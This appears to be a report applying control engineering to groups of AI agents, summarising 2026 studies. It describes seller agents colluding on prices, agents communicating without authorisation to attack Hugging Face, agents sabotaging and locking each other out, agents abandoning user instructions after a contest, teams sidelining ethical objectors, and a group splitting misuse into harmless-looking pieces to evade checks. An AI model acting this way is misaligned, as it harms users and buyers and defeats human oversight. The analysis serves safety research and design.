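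Working without a coordinator can waste most of a group's effort. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. At first the compiler failed many separate tests, and each agent worked on a different one. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, a single very large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler, so that different agents encountered different bugs.

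These cases have the same cause as the correlated errors of models that answer separately. But a shared answer harms a voting committee only if it is wrong, whereas the branch name and the bug fixes were fine in themselves and caused trouble only because so many agents chose them. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in ordinary use, where they will have different histories and will not all run the same model.

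### Coordination that nobody requested

Similar agents can also coordinate when their users would not want them to. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a market, all with the same costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without any direct communication, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

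The sellers coordinated through the listings without exchanging messages, as units on a power grid do through its frequency. They could also infer from a seller's price what it was willing to charge, much as the second controller in Witsenhausen's problem can learn from the first controller's move. Designers want coordination in the grid and in Witsenhausen's problem, but coordination among the sellers harms buyers, and removing the private channel did not prevent it.

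In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated without authorisation and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the independent evaluator METR. METR counted roughly 1,200 communicating agents. The closest engineering failure is a hidden link between supposedly separate channels, although engineers usually create such links by mistake, whereas the agents ​created these links themselves.

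### Preferences that depend on the size of the group

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how a group of agents settles on a convention. In each encounter, two agents each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated groups using these probabilities, which let them include far more agents than they could have run directly.

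A single GPT-4o agent initially had no preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of these agents did, and the preference was stronger in larger groups.

| Agents in the group | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In other cases, interaction strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, or reversed it. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with similar individual preferences could also settle on different words as groups. When the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

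Group size matters here as it does in the worked example, where four controllers are stable and five are not. In both cases, testing one member or a small group can give the wrong answer for a larger group. However, groups of agents usually become more predictable as they grow, because chance matters less. A stability analysis by Flint and colleagues explains most of the results. Usually, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word is stable but more starting points lead to the favoured one. In large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", agreement on neither word was stable, so the groups never agreed.

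The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A designer could not have calculated this size from a single number such as a gain. All the agents in a group ran the same model and could meet any other agent, and the four models tested are older. The study measured preferences between words, which are very different from harmful decisions.

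### How conformity can trap a group

A group may also settle on an opinion that its members would not choose by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported opinion A or B. One agent at a time received a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. If m is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, the probability that the agent chooses A is approximately

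½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The first force, β, is the agent's tendency to follow the majority. The second, h, is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A. A group can become trapped in the opinion it leans against if β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the right side is about 0.27. If h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. But if 90% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time, so support for B rises to about 96% and stays there. If h is 0.3, the leaning is strong enough for the group to return to A from the same starting point.

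When opinions are evenly divided and the model has no leaning, β is the gain of the loop. If β is below 1, a small majority tends to disappear, as the small-gain theorem would suggest. If it is above 1, the majority grows, but unlike the output of an unstable controller, it eventually settles because support cannot exceed 100%. The group is then more like a buckled beam, which is also stable in the wrong shape. The researchers found that temporarily adding agents with a fixed opinion could push a group into this state, and that the group stayed there after those agents left.

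De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to tea and coffee. The condition held for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In simulations that started with 95% of the agents on the side opposed to the group's own leaning, the condition accurately predicted which groups would stay on that side. The group's leaning may have nothing to do with human values. Larger models generally followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families.

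The setting probably encourages conformity. Agents received no arguments and had no memory, even of their own previous opinion, so the list of other opinions was almost their only information. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed agents on a grid where each received the opinions of only four neighbours. In that study, the models' own leanings had much more influence than conformity. The two studies used different models and methods, so the number of visible neighbours may not be the only reason the results differed.

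Agents also conform in conversation. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents that privately disagreed with the group went along with it in public 64% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 82% with Qwen3 235B. Removing two parts of the prompt that might have encouraged this reduced the rates only to 53% and 69%. When the agents later estimated the group's opinion in private, they underestimated a true rate of 80% by 14 to 38 percentage points. The senders' own queue can similarly distort BBR's estimate of a route's delay. BBR corrects its estimate once the queue empties, but agents that keep conforming give each other no chance to correct theirs.

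### Facts that only one agent has

Conformity is especially harmful when one member has the decisive information. Anthropic divided facts among groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts held by individual members showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the models could solve the problem.

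*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a similar loss when it tested pairs of agents using 11 models from seven companies. Some pairs used the same model and others used different ones. A single agent with all the information could solve every task, but pairs that had to combine their information did worse. In some cases an agent made up facts or accepted its partner's answer without checking.

The difficulty in Witsenhausen's problem also comes from information that one controller has and the other lacks. But those controllers have no direct link, whereas the agents could say anything to each other. The agents' failure is closer to that of a middle-value selector, which discards a single unusual reading even if it is accurate. This is sensible when a faulty sensor probably caused the reading, but not when one member of a group knows something the others don't.

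Making agents more willing to believe each other would also make them easier to mislead. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 therefore did well both at using a lone truthful report and at resisting a lone false one.

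### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also have conflicting goals that sharing information won't reconcile. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

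Over 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or did not settle within the four hours. Greater ability did not always make the conflict milder, because Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating.

Two isochronous governors with different reference frequencies work against each other in a similar way until one reaches a limit. Droop resolves that conflict by allowing a small error in each governor, but writing a program partly in each of three languages would not satisfy everyone. The agents also escalated, which governors cannot do, and in many runs they apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to decide. A truce may still leave users dissatisfied. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.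 One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

### Teams that lose sight of a constraint

When agents with a common goal divide the work, a constraint can disappear. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were business proposals based on real enforcement actions by US agencies, and two were programs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, a less ethical solution could produce a better business result. Some teams had managers, so they were not fully decentralised, but varying the structure across 90 teams made little difference.

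With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers, and scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed targeting customers in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

Single agents refused more often than teams, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in the proposals' ethics scores. A language model did most of the grading, which could have introduced bias. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

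The records of the teams' work suggest two causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, worked on them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents raised objections, but others ignored their emails and then left them out of later discussions. Spain's voltage control had a weakness like the first cause, because the rules for wind and solar plants did not include a task the whole grid depended on. The second cause resembles a flight computer disconnecting a channel that disagrees with the others. However, a flight computer's monitor compares channels that have the same task, while these agents had different tasks and the objectors were often the only ones considering the whole proposal.

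The results depended strongly on the model. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model almost eliminated the difference in two settings. In the third it improved single agents and teams equally, so the difference remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference for two GPT models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Teams therefore do not always behave worse than single agents, but tests of single agents cannot show whether they will. Single-agent tests are still the norm. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the only multi-agent evaluations in the documents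 developers publish with their models are a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests in the document for Anthropic's Opus 5.

### Where coordination worked

Groups do much better when their members' tasks are nearly independent. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched an assigned section found 21. The group processed about four times as much text, and about half the flaws it found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, the two approaches found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text processed. They had only 12 flaws in common, because the group's members specialised and chose for themselves where to search.

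An agent that missed a flaw did not harm the other agents' work. In terms of the small-gain theorem, the links between the agents were weak. The theorem explains why errors did not spread, but not why sharing tools and discoveries helped.

Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a game, a task that created much stronger dependencies between their work. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents produced many conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still completed most of their changes. The games were poor with every model, so better coordination did not make up for poor judgement about the product.

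Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator, yet they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, for just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder. A similar arrangement failed at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they held on to their claims for too long. Even after the claiming method was improved, they avoided difficult tasks. Cursor solved most of these problems by having some agents plan the work and others carry it out.

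A coordinator can cause failures of its own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 1,702 records of failed runs as coordination failures. In 1,379 of them, a moderator, a supervisor or the step that combined the answers chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse. The voter in an aircraft is a similar weak point, but its rule is simple enough to test thoroughly.

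Simple conflicts may not need a coordinator. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) had agents decide, without discussion, which of them should take a disputed goal. Agents using five of the seven models agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts, while those using two Llama models agreed on 71% and 61%. Groups using the Gemma 4 models needed just under 14 steps on average to finish, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment and 16.1 for a simple program in which each agent took the most convenient goal.

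### Groups that are not all alike

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, which makes identical choices more likely. Different models might cancel out each other's tendencies, but they may also fail to understand each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to cooperate with independently developed partners. Leading models struggled even in very simple settings, largely because they reasoned poorly about their partners' beliefs.

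Ezaki and colleagues also put people and agents on the same two roads. Twelve groups of 20 people had kept close to an even split and averaged about 62 minutes, whether or not they received the warning. Some people usually followed the message, while others usually avoided the road it named. In groups of 15 agents and five people, all of whom received the warning, the agents crowded onto one road and the people learned to take the other. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

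Internet senders can divide a link just as unequally when CUBIC competes with BBR. But those algorithms follow fixed rules, so an engineer can test the combination in advance. The people on the roads changed their behaviour during the experiment, and testing the agents alone would not have revealed the resulting inequality.

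## What control engineering offers the design of multi-component AI

Designers can limit the effects of a language model's output, even though they cannot set the model's gain. Several proposals take this approach, and the most literal one applies the control scheme of an industrial plant to AI agents.

### One agent per feedback loop

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, assign one language-model agent to each feedback loop. Each agent receives the variable it controls, the target value and its priority rank. An orchestrator combines the agents' outputs with selectors, which pass on the largest or smallest of their inputs.

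Their test case is the ventilation of a dairy barn. As an illustration, suppose the fan normally runs at 50% and three agents propose speeds on a cold night:

1. The air-quality agent proposes 70%. The first selector takes the larger of 50% and 70%, which is 70%.
2. The frost-protection agent proposes 20%. The second selector takes the smaller value, 20%.
3. The agent that guards against dangerous levels of carbon dioxide proposes 30%. The last selector takes the larger value, 30%.

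Later selectors have higher priority, so carbon dioxide overrides frost, and frost overrides ordinary air quality. This is committee control with a fixed rule, without negotiation between the agents.

Nogueira and Skogestad ran the agents on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that fits on one consumer graphics card. The scenario covered four days with a decision every five minutes, or about 1,150 rounds. Each decision came with a written explanation for the plant's logbook. One version of the orchestrator followed fixed rules, and another used Claude at a slower pace.

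According to the paper, the orchestrator resolves every conflict deterministically, whatever the language models output. This guarantees the order of priority but not the quality of the proposals. If the carbon dioxide agent wrongly proposed 100%, the last selector would pass that on and the barn might freeze. With Claude as the orchestrator, the guarantee would hold only if fixed selectors still made the final choice.

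The barn is also an easy test, because conventional controllers can already run one. Skogestad (2026) says in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* that selectors and simple feedback controllers are enough to handle conflicting constraints that academics thought required a process model. The agents therefore mainly add the written explanations.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews several control-inspired designs for AI agents and concludes that none explains what happens when the controlled agents interact. That is slightly too strong for the barn design, whose selectors settle direct conflicts. But selectors do not show whether the loops stay stable when each agent's decision changes the air that the others measure.

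### A stability budget for one agent

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) treats an AI agent as part of the control loop. It defines agency as the authority to change the controller during operation, and distinguishes five levels of it. At the first level, the agent follows a fixed rule. At higher levels it can also adjust parameters, switch between controllers or tools, rearrange how the components connect, and finally revise its goals.

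Each kind of change uses up some of the system's stability. Their condition is

γ > Lρ + Mη + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂

Here γ is the rate at which disturbances die out if the agent changes nothing. The first two terms on the right account for adjusting parameters at speed ρ and revising the design at speed η, where L and M measure how sensitive the system is to these changes. The third accounts for the total delay τ. The last two account for switching controllers and rearranging components. T₁ and T₂ are the average times between such changes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are upper bounds on how much one change can enlarge a disturbance.

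Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with γ = 0.609. The table shows how much of this budget each mechanism used.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting parameters | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining margin | 0.217 | −4.662 |

In the stable run, the delay was 0.03 seconds, and the budget would have allowed a switch every 1.9 seconds on average. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, switches would have to be at least 3.3 seconds apart. With 0.2 seconds, delay and adjustment alone would exceed the budget, so no rate of switching would satisfy the condition. A language model often takes longer than 0.2 seconds to answer, so it could not safely run such a fast loop, whereas a five-minute wait is acceptable in a barn.

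Hysteresis can slow switching by requiring strong evidence before the agent switches back. Suppose the agent switches one way when a score rises to +2 and the other way when the score falls to −2. If the score changes by at most 1 per second, switches are at least four seconds apart.

The simulations provide limited support for the budget. The unstable run exceeded it almost ninefold, so it did not test the budget's accuracy near the limit. Meeting the budget is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a system that exceeds it may still be stable. The simulations included no language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the required limits may be hard to establish for one. They also set errors in interpreting language to zero.

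Eslami and Yu analyse a single agent but point out a difficulty for groups. Suppose three agents share a budget of 0.609 and use 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. Each would pass a test on its own, but together they use 0.75. No agent can check alone whether the total is within budget, so the group needs a way to divide the budget or a supervisor that enforces it. The paper leaves both to future work.

### Separate roles and separate organisations

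Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes dividing the work by role. Some models generate alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with budgets and deadlines. Independent monitors check the results, and people guide the process. A single powerful model could fill several of these roles, but the other components would have to be able to read its plans. A secret plan would therefore be harder to carry out than if one agent did everything.

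Drexler's argument is not tested by experiment, and it depends on the critics being independent. One commenter suggested checking each plan against 10 to 20 other models, but in Kohli's test nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Another commenter objected that a group of mostly well-behaved models could still drift towards harmful goals, for example because models in different roles compete for larger budgets. Dividing work into narrow roles can also cause a constraint to be overlooked, as happened in the business teams that Shen and colleagues studied, so at least one critic has to judge the whole plan. A third commenter asked for a comparison with control theory and game theory, which the proposal lacks.

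Drexler's roles assume that someone can assign them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sort systems by who has that authority:

| Type of governance | Who sets the rules | Closest engineering case |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Flight computers on one aircraft |
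| Federated | Several organisations agree on common rules | An interconnected power grid |
| Open | No central authority | Internet congestion control |

The engineering cases are an addition here, but they fit the report's main point that the available controls depend on who can enforce them. Boeing could choose every computer and voter on the 777. A grid operator needs the owners of power stations to comply, and nobody can make every internet sender slow down. The report offers a framework for analysis but does not test whether particular controls work.

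### Teams with and without an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising agents on the same tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their results together without checking or voting.
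- In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with each other.
- In central teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let agents talk directly.

Every arrangement had the same budget, averaging about 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per trial. The table compares each team's success rate with the single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

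| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Decentralised team | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Teams did best when the work divided naturally into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news. But in Minecraft planning, the steps depend on each other. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A central team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages. On the sixth benchmark, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent teams did about 2% better than a single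 agent and central teams did 19% worse.

The paper's best-known figures are its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Averaged over all the tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent teams 37.0%, so the independent teams failed 1.18 times as often, not 17 times. Decentralised and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect on success.

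*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the figures for independent and central teams alongside a theorem about failure rates. If each of n agents fails with probability p and any error spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. With p = 0.1, a team of four fails 3.4 times as often as one agent. A hub that catches three-quarters of the errors lowers that ratio to just under 1. The theorem assumes that errors are independent and that the hub catches a constant proportion of them.

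A hub can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors reached most of a group quickly when messages passed through a hub, and more slowly in decentralised groups. In its model, an error initially grows if the rate at which agents pass it on, multiplied by the network's spectral radius, exceeds the rate at which they recover, a condition much like those for engineered networks. The two studies are compatible, because an orchestrator can stop errors if it checks its workers' results, but can spread them to everyone if it only relays those results.

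### Whether stronger models need teams

Kim and colleagues report that, on average, teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. But decentralised teams still helped with office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

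The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers call this their most robust finding, but the result that passes their strictest test is that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. The separate term for diminishing returns is no longer clearly significant after correcting for either multiple comparisons or the small number of benchmarks. The fitted model did choose the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations the researchers had held back, though these came from the same six benchmarks.

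The models are now more than a year old, and 4,800 tokens is very little for current agents, which can work on one task for hours. The fit's predictions of team performance in web research were off by about 6 percentage points on average for newer models it had not included. Other 2026 papers cite similar findings. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites Tran and Kiela's finding that single agents outperformed teams at reasoning over several connected facts when token budgets were equal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites repeated findings that single agents match or beat teams at lower cost. But comparisons at equal budgets leave out one reason for using teams, which is to put more computation into a task than a single agent can use.

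### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group.

In their model, each agent can act without permission, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The person knows the true value u of the action but sometimes makes mistakes, approving it with probability

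e^(u/β) / (1 + e^(u/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when all the other agents are off. If its estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent defers when it is uncertain enough about the value of its action. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Second, in every such equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

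Agrawal and colleagues construct a failure case with two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the total profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. With β = 1, the limit for individual corrigibility is 0.5, so both agents are just inside it. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

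| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same is true with the roles reversed. But if both wait, agent 1 gains by launching (0.41 rather than 0.39), and agent 2 then gains by launching too (0.10 rather than 0.03). The only equilibrium is for both to launch. Each agent launches because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and the manager might otherwise approve only that campaign.

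The general rule depends on an agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 estimates that this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The mean is far above the limit, so agent 1 launches. Splitting the budget has reduced agent 1's uncertainty more than its expected gain.

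If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, each agent's marginal contribution is the value of its own action, whatever the others do. Individual corrigibility then guarantees group corrigibility for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small interaction can remove the guarantee. An agent with μ = 0.4 is within the limit of 0.5, but a joint benefit of 0.15 raises μ to 0.55, which exceeds it. An agent that starts at 0.3 would reach only 0.45. Corrigibility can therefore survive weak interactions if designers leave a margin, as stability does under the small-gain theorem.

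The result depends on agents that expect the manager to make mistakes and can act without approval. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting. The model also has only one manager, and the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. The result is a proof about idealised agents and gives no evidence of how often language models behave this way. The example suggests making a launch impossible without the manager's key, so that safety does not depend on the agents preferring to wait.

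### Which assumptions still hold

The engineering guarantees rest on assumptions that hold only partly for language-model agents.

| Assumption | In engineered systems | With language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded responses | An inverter's slope limits its reaction | Holds for actions that a separate program limits, but not for the effect of a message |
| Fixed rules | A governor keeps its droop setting | Weights may stay fixed, but memory, instructions and model updates change behaviour |
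| A measurable shared signal | Every generator can measure the frequency | Exists for queues, spending and test results, but not for honesty or good judgement |
| No strategic behaviour | A governor does not predict what others will do | Fails when agents anticipate, deceive or coordinate with each other |

The first assumption is the easiest to restore, because a program can cap the number of requests, the size of a payment or the range of a valve setting regardless of what the model outputs. The effect of a message is harder to limit, because even a short one may change nothing or make its recipient abandon a task. The average rates in *From Spark to Fire* therefore measure past behaviour and are not upper limits.

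It is harder to guarantee that an agent will follow a fixed rule, because an agent that remembers earlier exchanges may respond differently to the same input later. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. Shared signals are also less reliable among agents, because an agent may be able to edit a test or write a misleading progress report, whereas a power station cannot make the grid frequency look normal without helping to correct it.

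### What designers can borrow

Several engineering methods need very little from the agents, because ordinary software can enforce them. Rate limits are the simplest. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute and each of 50 agents may send two. If another 50 agents join under the same limit, together they can all send twice what the server can handle. If the server instead divides a shared allowance of 100 among the agents present, the total stays within capacity however many join. The server should divide the allowance by user rather than by agent, because an agent that can start others could otherwise multiply its share, as internet senders do by opening more connections.

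Backing off after a failure would also have helped the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue, but the queue would have had to enforce it. Random waiting times keep the agents from all retrying at the same time.

Diversity and simple arbiters prevent other kinds of failure. Software can assign agents different starting points instead of relying on them to choose different ones. It can also decide which agent may edit a file, or apply a selector like the barn's. Such an arbiter is as easy to test as an aircraft's voter, but its simplicity limits its use. A selector that takes the larger of two values can't choose between two research plans.

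*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) combines diversity with slow supervision in a system for codebreaking research. A principal agent sets the goal and the limits on computation, then goes inactive. A coordinator runs continuously and gives its subagents different questions, so that they develop separate ideas before any group discussion. The principal reactivates only when a person contacts it, or when the coordinator reports a verified breakthrough or asks whether to stop. This saves computation, but the principal depends on the coordinator to notice and report problems, whereas a grid's central computer measures the frequency itself. A safer version would include an alarm outside the coordinator's control.

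Slow supervision also needs fast automatic limits below it, as the manual switching of reactors in Spain did. Agents can send thousands of requests while a supervisor reads one report, so these limits have to contain the damage until someone can intervene.

### Agents that learn, persuade and pursue goals

The case against applying control engineering to multi-component AI is strongest when agents can change the system the limits were designed for. Control theory can handle hostile disturbances as long as they stay within known bounds and enter through known links. An agent with a goal may look for other links, as the OpenAI agents that METR investigated did. Any calculation that omits those links would be wrong.

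Learning creates a related problem. Whereas a governor that reaches its limit stays there, an agent that keeps running into a limit may find an action that the limit does not cover, and rewarding it for finished tasks could reinforce that behaviour. Separating roles can also fail, because a planner that can write freely to its critic can persuade it to accept a bad plan. Designers could restrict messages to a few permitted values, but this would remove much of the reason for using language models.

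These objections are much weaker for limits that agents cannot change and that cover every relevant action. A spending cap works against a persuasive agent as well as an obedient one, provided that all payments pass through it. Such limits do not help when the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. Anderson describes a group called GTG-1002 that used Claude to divide its tasks into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out. Checking the pieces one at a time could not reveal their purpose. That would have required monitoring the whole job, and local control is meant to work without such system-wide knowledge.
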